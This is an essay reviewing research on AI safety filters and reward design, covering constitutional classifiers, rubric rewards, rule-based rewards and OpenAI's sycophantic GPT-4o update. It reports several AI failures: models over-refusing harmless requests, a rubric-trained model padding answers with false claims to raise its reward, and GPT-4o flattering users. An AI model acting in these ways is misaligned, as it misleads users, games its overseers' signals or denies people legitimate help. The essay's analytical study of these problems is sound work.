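Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on text labelled harmful and text labelled harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built them to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team started with lists of harmful and harmless subjects. In the version for chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is on the harmful list, while high-school chemistry and common medications are on the harmless one. A language model wrote questions and answers on subjects from both lists, and the team translated and paraphrased them to add variety. They also added harmless text from contractors.

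One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the output. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate crosses a threshold. Because one high estimate is enough, the system has more chances to stop a long harmless response by mistake. Training therefore starts by correcting each estimate separately and gradually shifts to correcting the highest estimate so far, which is closer to how the filter works in practice.

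The first version favoured security over convenience. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat it, and none of their reports contained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But it also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, a rate that would make it unusable.

For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects, reset the thresholds and varied the training text more. When they applied this method to the original weapons rules, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, and fewer attacks succeeded in an automated test. New thresholds alone probably wouldn't improve both, so the filter probably became better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Sharma and colleagues call specifying permitted content "essential for limiting over-refusals". The comparison supports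 this claim, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the longer list because the team made the other changes at the same time.

The chemical weapons version of the classifiers was tested more fully. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. With the classifiers, the whole system blocked 95% of automated attempts to obtain forbidden information, compared with 14% without them. The 95% figure doesn't measure the classifiers' recall, because the model itself also refused some requests and an attempt counted as successful only if the answer contained enough harmful detail.

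The trained classifiers also did better than judges made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three different ways. They blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. The advantage may come from the training examples, the choice of thresholds or both.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. Under such a rule, training on harmless examples can also help a filter catch more harm. If the training lowers the scores of harmless text, the developer can use a stricter threshold without exceeding the false-positive limit.

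### When harm is rare

Suppose a filter checks a million responses, 1,000 of which are harmful. With 95% recall, it catches 950 of them. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in eleven flagged responses is harmful, even though both rates sound good.

| Recall | False positive rate | Harmful responses caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
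|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 16.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

Raising recall to 99% catches 40 more harmful responses but hardly changes the share of flags that are correct, while halving the false positive rate nearly doubles that share. If adding harmful examples mainly improves recall and adding harmless ones mainly reduces false positives, then adding harmless examples does more to increase the share of flags that are correct.

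Whether they are also more valuable depends on how much damage a miss does. Halving the false positive rate prevents 4,995 false alarms, while raising recall to 99% prevents 40 misses. The two improvements are equally valuable if one miss does as much damage as about 125 false alarms. A miss probably does less damage than that for rude language, so reducing false alarms should come first. For instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, the extra recall is far more valuable.

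Small false positive rates are also hard to measure without a lot of harmless text. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses would flag five on average in a sample of 5,000, but it could easily flag two or nine by chance. At the same rate, a test on 3,000 harmless responses would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

These calculations also assume that the responses a filter checks in use resemble those in the test. Penalising a model in training for responses the filter flags can make the filter's later verdicts less informative, because training then favours responses that the filter scores as harmless, whether or not they are.

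### Which harmless examples help

Adding more harmless text at random may do little, because a filter already gives most everyday conversation a low harm score. Suppose 1% of the harmless responses in the previous example discuss dangerous subjects for good reasons, such as teaching safety, and the filter blocks half of them, producing 4,995 false alarms. Blocking 0.5% of the other harmless responses adds about 4,945 more. The overall false positive rate is still about 1%, but a safety teacher would find half of the answers blocked. Fixing the false alarms on dangerous subjects takes harmless examples close to the boundary, while fixing those on ordinary subjects takes ordinary examples.

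*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open filter trained on 1.26 million records, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary. The filter checks users' prompts, not a model's responses, but the labelling problem is much the same. For each narrow category of harm, the developers generated harmless prompts on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a prompt about arson and one about investigating a fire may both contain the word "accelerant", so the filter can't tell them apart by that word alone.

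On seven public tests, the version with 0.8 billion parameters had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The developers report that its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was higher than that of any other open filter they tried, including models with up to 27 billion parameters. A version with 4 billion parameters had a lower false positive rate of 3.5%. The company ran these tests itself. The filters also differ in more than their harmless examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the matched pairs contributed.

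If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the smaller filter, at its measured rates, would catch 905 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in every million and wrongly flag about 43,000 harmless ones. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because safety tests tend to contain more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does. Still, a filter that scores best on such tests could be a poor choice for an application that blocks every flagged prompt. The developers suggest that an application could instead send less certain cases to a larger classifier or a person.

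### A middle category and a second check

Qwen3Guard, another open filter, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*. The controversial label lets a developer decide separately how to handle text that is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly harmful.

Suppose such a filter labels the million responses as follows:

| | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
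| Harmful responses | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Harmless responses | 999 | 8,991 | 989,010 |

Blocking both "unsafe" and "controversial" responses catches 950 harmful responses and raises 9,990 false alarms, as before. Blocking only "unsafe" responses removes about 90% of the false alarms but catches only 800 harmful responses. The developer can do better by sending the controversial group to a slower, more accurate check. If that check catches 90% of the harmful responses it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it adds 135 catches and about 450 false alarms. The combined system then catches 935 harmful responses with about 1,450 false alarms, and the slower check examines fewer than 1% of all responses.

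Anthropic's later filter also works in two stages, but it uses a score instead of a middle label. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The two-stage system refused 0.05% of production traffic and added 3.5% to the computation required. A single large classifier that checked every exchange refused 0.038% but added 150%. Red teamers also found high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system 43% less often.

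In a million queries, the probe would pass about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the system would refuse about 500. The second classifier must therefore clear more than 99% of what it receives, so the probe can raise many false alarms without blocking many users. The second classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, so the probe needs high recall more than a low false positive rate.

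Most refusals can be wrong even when the refusal rate is only 0.05%. If one query in 100,000 sought the kind of help this filter is meant to block, a million queries would contain ten such queries. The filter would refuse 500, so even if it caught all ten, 490 of its refusals would be wrong.

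## Studies of wording: principles, scoring rubrics and questions to raters

Studies of wording test whether people and language models reach the same verdicts when equivalent instructions are phrased differently. For example, "choose the more honest response" and "choose the less dishonest response" should lead to the same verdicts.

### Positive and negative principles

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested 185 principles of the kind that Constitutional AI uses. Their sources included Anthropic's original principles, suggestions from the public and psychological research on human values. A language model rewrote each principle to begin "Choose the response that". Two of the researchers then labelled each principle positive if it described what a response should contain and negative if it described what to avoid.

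They applied the principles to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two responses. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, chose between the same two responses under each principle, which produced 333,000 verdicts. It agreed with the human choice 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement under individual principles ranged from 51.1% to 62.5%.

Positive principles matched human choices more often, with an odds ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Splitting the ratio evenly around the odds for the 57.8% average gives about 55% agreement for negative principles and 61% for positive ones, a difference of about 6 percentage points (about 5 to 7 across the confidence interval). Kyrychenko and colleagues describe positive principles as "27% more likely"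 to match human choices, but that would mean a rise from 55% to 70%.

Even this modest difference may not come from the wording. The paper illustrates the contrast with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but the 185 principles aren't matched pairs like this. The three with the lowest agreement are against building a relationship with the user, posing as a medical authority and giving financial advice. The three with the highest agreement are about caring for others. A rule about financial advice doesn't help the judge compare responses to a request for a cake recipe, so we would expect agreement close to 50% however the rule is worded.

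The judge may also have relied only partly on the principles. In a check on 50 examples, Llama-3-8B picked the intended response 90% of the time under the right principle and 77% of the time under a principle written for a different question. Kyrychenko and colleagues attribute the 77% to many principles also suiting the other questions. But the result would look the same if the model often picked the response it would have picked without any principle. The people whose choices it had to match never saw the principles, so the experiment tests how one small model applies them and doesn't show which wording works for people.

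### The pattern reversed after training

The researchers then trained a version of the same model on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, using principles drawn at random from Anthropic's 58. They trained it with ORPO, which, like DPO, uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Llama-3-8B compared the trained model's responses to 300 test prompts with the starting model's, under each of the 58 principles. A win rate above 0.5 means Llama-3-8B judged the trained model's response to fit the principle better more than half the time.

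The ten principles with the highest win rates all had rates of at least 0.55, and eight of them were negative. The ten with the lowest all had rates below 0.35, and eight of them were positive. The table gives examples from both groups.

| The response that... | Label | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| is least threatening or aggressive | negative | 0.627 |
| does not give the impression of medical authority | negative | 0.620 |
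| is most harmless, helpful, and honest | positive | 0.577 |
| is least racist, sexist, and discriminatory | negative | 0.347 |
| is the most helpful, honest, and harmless | positive | 0.337 |
| recognizes a right to universal equality | positive | 0.287 |
| answers in a friendly manner | positive | 0.257 |
| shows moral awareness without sounding condescending | negative | 0.233 |

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that specific prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract ideals such as benefiting humanity. But they also labelled each principle as being about either specific behaviour or general traits, and the five with the lowest win rates are all labelled as behaviour, which doesn't fit their suggestion well.

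The subject of the training data is a simpler explanation. All the conversations were about harmlessness, and a model that becomes more cautious will probably sound less aggressive and avoid posing as a doctor, but it may also become less friendly. Four of the eight negative principles near the top are close variants about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy backgrounds. When a positive and a negative principle are about similar things, like the two on equality and discrimination, both have low win rates.

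The two principles about being helpful, honest and harmless list the same three adjectives in different orders, but their win rates differ by 24 points. A difference that large on 300 prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appeared with a second trained model. The judge may have given most weight to the first adjective, since "harmless" suits a cautious model better than "helpful" does. The order of the adjectives had a far larger effect here than positive wording did in the first experiment.

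The win rate averaged 0.455 across all 58 principles, so by this measure the trained model followed its constitution slightly less well than the starting model. On separate safety tests it did better, resisting more jailbreaks and refusing fewer harmless requests. A second model, trained on only 15 of the principles, improved further on both. However, these comparisons changed which rules the models learned, so they don't isolate the effect of wording. That would require training two models on the same rules, worded positively for one and negatively for the other.

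Testing principles one at a time may also miss how they work together. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, asked 51 people to compare two constitutions, and 41 personally preferred the same one. When another 50 people rated the principles individually, those from the two constitutions scored about the same. Some of this difference may arise because people saw the constitutions side by side but the principles separately.

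### The same rule worded both ways

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, compared matched wordings, which the principles lacked. They wrote 12 criteria for how a helper should behave in an emotional support conversation, each as a requirement and as a negated sentence with the same meaning, in English and Korean. Six inexpensive models marked each criterion as met, violated or not applicable. A model's verdict changed with the wording in 12.1% of cases in English and 14.1% in Korean.

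Negation also made models from different developers disagree more. On short test cases written for the study, their agreement fell from 0.89 for requirements to 0.78 for negated criteria in English, and from 0.83 to 0.51 in Korean. These figures are Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In one Korean case, the criterion was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, then marked the criterion as violated.

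Turning a requirement into an equivalent prohibition creates a double negative, which is harder to read than most prohibitions. "Does not give financial advice", for example, has only one negative. The study therefore measures the difficulty of negated grammar more than the effect of asking about faults. Some verdicts would also have changed without rewording, because the models didn't always return the same verdict for an identical request. Han and Kim had no human labels, so they can't say which wording produced more accurate verdicts. They recommend that developers word Korean requirements affirmatively where possible.

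The problem may be smaller in stronger models. Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran for reference, never changed its verdict between the two English wordings on the same test cases. But it was allowed to reason first, while the other models had reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so either its strength or the reasoning could explain its consistency.

The opposite test is to reverse a criterion's meaning and see whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with medical answers from two models, using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of the other's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because an answer that never mentions aspirin satisfies neither "recommends aspirin" nor "advises against aspirin". But the judge also did poorly in a second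 test, which kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed in only 37.7% of those pairs.

Comparing positive and negative questions also requires care with the answer labels. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how judges respond to rewording, originally paired a question about accuracy with "does this response contain factual errors?" A "yes" to one means the opposite of a "yes" to the other, but the scoring treated them as equivalent, so a judge that answered both questions correctly appeared to contradict itself. Its developers removed such pairs from the test.

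Reversing the numbers on a rating scale can also change the scores a judge gives. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test that renumbered the levels of a scale, kept their definitions and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. Agreement with the original scores fell by more than the judge's normal variation in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, although in four of those the drop was no more than 0.02. A developer who replaces a safety scale with a harm scale should therefore reset the filter's threshold using fresh scores.

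### Criteria that subtract points

A scoring rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations, uses rubrics written by doctors, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. A response gains points for desirable content, such as advice to seek emergency care when needed, and loses points for faults. The grader divides the total by the most points the response could have earned.

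Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training. A prompt for generating them in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall", the last covering common mistakes and omissions. There are at least three ways to turn such faults into a reward:

- The fault can subtract points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula, which divides the total by the sum of the positive points and raises any negative result to zero.
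- Avoiding the fault can earn points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula of this kind and divide by the sum of all points, ignoring their signs.
- The fault can cancel the credit for everything else, as in *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images.

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for explaining the treatment and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose.

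| Response | Fault subtracts | Avoidance earns | Fault cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment, safe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis and treatment, unsafe dose | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Treatment only, safe | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Nothing useful, safe | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Nothing useful, unsafe dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two methods provide almost the same training signal. Deducting 4 points for a fault gives the same score as awarding 4 points for avoiding it, minus a constant 4. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes a constant of this kind in its reward formula. GRPO removes such constants, along with the difference in scale between dividing by 8 and dividing by 12.

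The floor at zero breaks this equivalence. Without it, the response in the last row would score −0.50 under the first method, well below a merely useless answer. With the floor, both score zero, so the penalty has no effect on responses that earn no points. A developer who wants to keep the penalty can remove the floor or give points for avoiding the fault.

Both methods also let good content compensate for dangerous content. In the example, the full answer with an unsafe dose scores higher than the safe answer that explains only the treatment, unless the penalty for the fault is more than 5 points. Cancelling all credit prevents this, but it gives the dangerous answer the same reward as a useless one. Like a very large safety penalty, it also makes false alarms damaging, because a single one removes all the credit the response earned.

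How a criterion describes a fault can determine whether the judge's mistakes raise or lower the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, compared with a panel of stronger models, wrongly accepted a criterion in 19.8% of its science verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%. A judge that tends to answer "yes" whatever the question will penalise too many responses when the criterion is "recommends an unsafe dose" and too few when it is "avoids recommending an unsafe dose". Other judges have the opposite tendency. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI judges agreed with 89 to 98% of the violations that people identified, but were stricter than people about accepting that a response had met a criterion.

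### When rubrics mostly list what to include

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the judge to verify correctness or check that something is absent carried 8.6%. On HealthBench the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. All the weights in their own training data were positive, so this comparison is about what the criteria test for, not whether they add or subtract points.

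They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on such rubrics, using a reliable judge. The share of "contains" criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At those weights, the rise added about 13 points to the reward on a 100-point scale, and the fall subtracted about 0.2.

On medical questions, three frontier models judging by the rubric chose the trained model's response for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's response for 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. The answers had become longer and contained more false claims.

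Mahmoud and colleagues argue that developers can list what an answer should contain, but can't list all the ways it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Cheng claims almost the opposite, that errors are easy to list and good qualities are not. Both can be right about different cases. A doctor can list the three facts an answer needs and name the one drug that would kill the patient, but can't anticipate every false sentence a model might add.

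The obvious remedy is to add criteria for accuracy and brevity or give such criteria more weight, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave this for future work. Their evidence is correlational, so scores on the "contains" criteria may have improved more because those criteria were easier to satisfy. A longer answer also has more room for mistakes, even if the rubric penalises mistakes heavily.

### Asking people which response is worse

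Developers usually ask raters which response is better, but Anthropic has also asked them to pick the more harmful one. Changing the question can affect a reward model only if people then choose differently, and Christian and colleagues suspect they do.

The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Eldar Shafir's 1993 paper *Choosing versus Rejecting*. In one problem, people decided a custody case between a parent who was average in every respect and one with strong advantages and disadvantages, such as a close relationship with the child but a lot of work travel. When asked who should get custody, 64% chose the second parent, and when asked who should be denied it, 55% chose the same parent. Shafir proposed that people look for reasons in favour when choosing and reasons against when rejecting.

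If raters treated responses this way, switching from one question to the other could reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose one response is bland and the other is very useful but contains a risky suggestion. With Shafir's percentages, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the useful but risky one 0.58 ahead if raters picked the better response, and 0.20 behind if they picked the worse one. Asking which response is worse would then be the better way to catch a harmful detail in an otherwise excellent answer.

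The effect may not be this dependable. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, repeated the custody problem with thousands of people and did not find Shafir's pattern. Raters who compare two full responses also have much more to read than a short list of traits, which could strengthen or weaken any effect of the question.

A survey by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how wording affects ratings in the kind of task that AI developers use. Fifteen participants rated two pairs of prompts for harm on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

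The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. If the standard deviation of 11.5 describes the two pairs, their average shifts were about 10 and 26 points. Yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed any rating by 15 points or more. An average shift of 26 points would require those two to move across almost the whole scale and everyone else to move nearly 15 points in the same direction. More importantly, the survey changed the wording of the prompts rather than asking one positive and one negative question, so it shows that harm ratings may depend on wording, but not that people answer "which is worse?" differently from "which is better?"

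Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed a larger set of harm ratings, from 100 people who had rated three pairs of equivalent prompts. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. But the average rating barely changed for two of the pairs, and changed by 15 points for the third. Differences that cancel out mainly add noise to a reward model's training data, while a shift in the average can teach the model to respond to the wording.

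People also give different answers to the same question when its wording hasn't changed. In another dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A study comparing "better" and "worse" questions would therefore need to ask some raters the same question twice, to measure how often their answers change. Less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than more consistent ones. So if raters answered one of the questions more carelessly, the number of responses labelled harmful could change even if the question didn't direct their attention to good or bad features.

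## Developers' reports on systems in use

For one of its early safety datasets, Anthropic asked raters which of two responses was more harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the results of training an assistant on their answers. Reports like this cover larger models and more data than most academic experiments, but developers usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a result.

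### Anthropic's "more harmful" labels

Raters talked with the model and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The first batch of data contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

Because there were only two responses, the question itself lost no information, but the conversation continued from the response the rater picked. After a few turns the assistant might have agreed to help plan a bank robbery, and both of the next candidate responses would build on that. Beyond the first turn, the dataset had no examples of sophisticated responses to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues write that it "only tells models what *not* to do".

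Many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and refusing is easier to learn than being helpful. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

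The developers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also recommended that other developers let raters pick the better response, but in early trials, raters who were trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused when asked to pick the least harmful response, and made mistakes. A developer could instead ask for the more harmful response and continue the conversation from the other one, although raters would then find it harder to test how far they could push the model.

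Bai and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't train a second model on data from the opposite question. When they varied the mix of helpfulness and harm data, a reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, so harm labels can't replace helpfulness labels. Larger models handled both datasets better. Giving the harm comparisons ten times their normal weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

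Anthropic used the same question about harm in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The reward model in that paper gives more harmful responses lower scores, so it rewards harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues also ran a small detection test that compares the two kinds of example more directly. They measured how far a model's internal activations on a prompt were from its activations on ordinary requests for help. Their best detector built without harmful examples had an AUROC of about 0.85, meaning that it rated a random harmful prompt as more unusual than a random harmless one about 85% of the time. Adding ten harmful examples raised this to 0.94. With ten examples, even the 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model without any.

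A few negative examples therefore helped more than a 4,000-fold increase in model size. A filter trained only on permitted text, like the version without these examples, can't tell harmful requests from merely unusual ones. The test covered only users' prompts. The harmful ones all came from the same red-teaming exercise, so ten examples might help less against a different kind of attack.

### Rule-based rewards

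OpenAI broke the judgement of a response into small true-or-false statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses threatening language". Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, list 21 of them. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ...

Each φ is one of these probabilities, or the probability that the response belongs to a broader class such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". Each w is a weight. The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on data with no unsafe requests.

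Whether a statement counts for or against a response depends on the request. Answering in full is desirable when the request is harmless and unacceptable when the model should refuse. Urging the user to seek professional help is a fault in a refusal of criminal advice, but a requirement when someone expresses a wish to harm themselves. For requests that the model should refuse outright, 12 of the 15 statements describe faults and only two describe things the response should contain. (The remaining one, partial compliance, has no fixed status.)

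Mu and colleagues chose the weights by fitting them to rankings. For each prompt, a model generated one ideal response, two flawed ones and one containing the forbidden content. They then searched for weights that would make each better response score at least one point higher than each worse one.

This procedure doesn't favour rewards or penalties. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 3 and a polite refusal a score of 1. The rules then have to favour the refusal by at least 3 points. Adding 3 to the refusal, subtracting 3 from the instructions, or adding 1.5 to the refusal and subtracting 1.5 from the instructions would work equally well. Mu and colleagues also used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and tends to split the adjustment evenly. The signs of the fitted weights therefore wouldn't show which kind of signal works better.

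The strength of the weights mattered. Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for one with disallowed content, and the same weights multiplied by ten. Models trained with these weights generally over-refused more than the one trained with fitted weights, although they were sometimes safer.

The main comparison used three models similar in size to GPT-4. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from safety rankings by experienced raters, who scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the rule-based reward instead of those rankings. Members of the research team reviewed responses without knowing which model wrote them. Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta, also checked responses to 790 prompts that OpenAI's moderation model had classified as unsafe. The figures are percentages.

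| Safety training | Unsafe responses, team's review | Over-refusal, team's review | Unsafe responses, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 |
| Human rankings | 0.0 | 15.3 | 1.2 |
| Rule-based reward | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Training with the rules removed more than half of the unsafe responses and slightly increased over-refusal, while training on human rankings removed nearly all of them but increased over-refusal much more. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they had the higher F1 score, 97.1 against 91.7, but that score gives safety and willingness to answer about equal weight. A developer who cares far more about preventing dangerous answers than needless refusals could reasonably prefer the model trained on human rankings. Both methods combine rewards with penalties, but they differ in who judged the responses, which examples the model imitated first, and whether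 the judgements passed through a reward model.

### Too few bad refusals

A mistake in the human data gives better evidence about whether the signal acts as a reward or a penalty. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human rankings refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. Its tendency to refuse also gave it a perfect safety score. Only a third of the training data for harmless prompts included a refusal ranked as bad, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

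To correct this, the team replaced one imperfect response to each harmless prompt with a stock refusal ranked as bad. The corrected model, shown in the table, no longer refused everything, but it still over-refused 15.3% of the time. Adding penalties for refusals thus reduced over-refusal, even though penalties are often blamed for it. The change came close to testing the effect of adding negative examples, but it also removed the responses that the refusals replaced.

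The judge's errors shifted the results in the direction that the calculations for fixed penalties predict. When Mu and colleagues used smaller language models to judge the statements, safety stayed about the same but over-refusal rose. The largest judge was right 93.6% of the time on average across the 21 statements, and the smallest 43.8%.

The largest checker was also more accurate about threatening language (99.6%) than about whether a response fully answered the request (82.9%). This difference is only weak support for Cheng's claim that errors are easier to check than good qualities, because threats were rare in the test data and a checker that never noticed one could score almost as well. The second-smallest checker scored 97.6% on threats and the smallest scored 2.9%, roughly what we'd expect if the first always answered "no" and the second always answered "yes".

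OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including in GPT-4o mini. It recommends rules for things that are easy to define and human feedback for things that aren't, such as the overall coherence of an essay.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

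OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI thought user feedback in particular had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

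Adding a new reward can change which answer training favours, even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for an honest correction than for a flattering answer, while the reward from user feedback is 2 points higher for the flattering answer. If the feedback reward is multiplied by 0.4 and added to the main reward, the correction still leads by 0.2 points. If it is multiplied by 0.6 instead, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour it.

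The 2-point lead for flattery could come from thumbs-up votes on flattery, thumbs-down votes on corrections, or both. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which suggests it found negative votes informative. But a user can vote down a correction because it was unwelcome. OpenAI doesn't say how many votes of each kind it used, how it converted them into rewards, or how much weight they had relative to the main reward. Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the positive or the negative votes contributed more to the lead.

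The only comparison is between the versions before and after the update, and withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once. Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy. More feedback from the same users might not have exposed the problem, since their approval was part of it. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give long-term satisfaction more weight.

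### Safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI's safety training mainly taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. This works badly when the request doesn't reveal the user's intentions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of two prompts for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the prompt was neutral, but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered other help.

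GPT-5's training used a different reward. One reward model scores a response's safety s from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

A fully compliant response gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets a score in between. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The scores below are made up.

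| Response to a risky request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

No reward is below zero, but training can still discourage a response. If the algorithm subtracts the average of these four rewards, 0.275, the general guidance gets +0.325, the answer with slightly too much detail +0.125, the bare refusal −0.175, and the dangerous answer −0.275. Training on this group would therefore make a minor violation more likely.

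Multiplying the scores also limits the damage from false alarms. If a harmless answer has h = 0.9 but the judge sometimes wrongly gives it s = 0, answering still gets a higher average reward than a bare refusal unless the judge makes that error more than 89% of the time. With a large fixed penalty, a much lower error rate can make refusing the better choice.

The drawback is that real risks also carry a smaller penalty. An answer with a 30% chance of being a severe violation earns 0.63 on average, slightly more than the safe guidance in the table. And because s can't fall below 0, a severe violation and a catastrophic one get the same reward, so only milder violations are graded by severity.

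Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new training on two otherwise matched models set up similarly to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when the prompt was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. They think this decline consists mostly of less serious failures.

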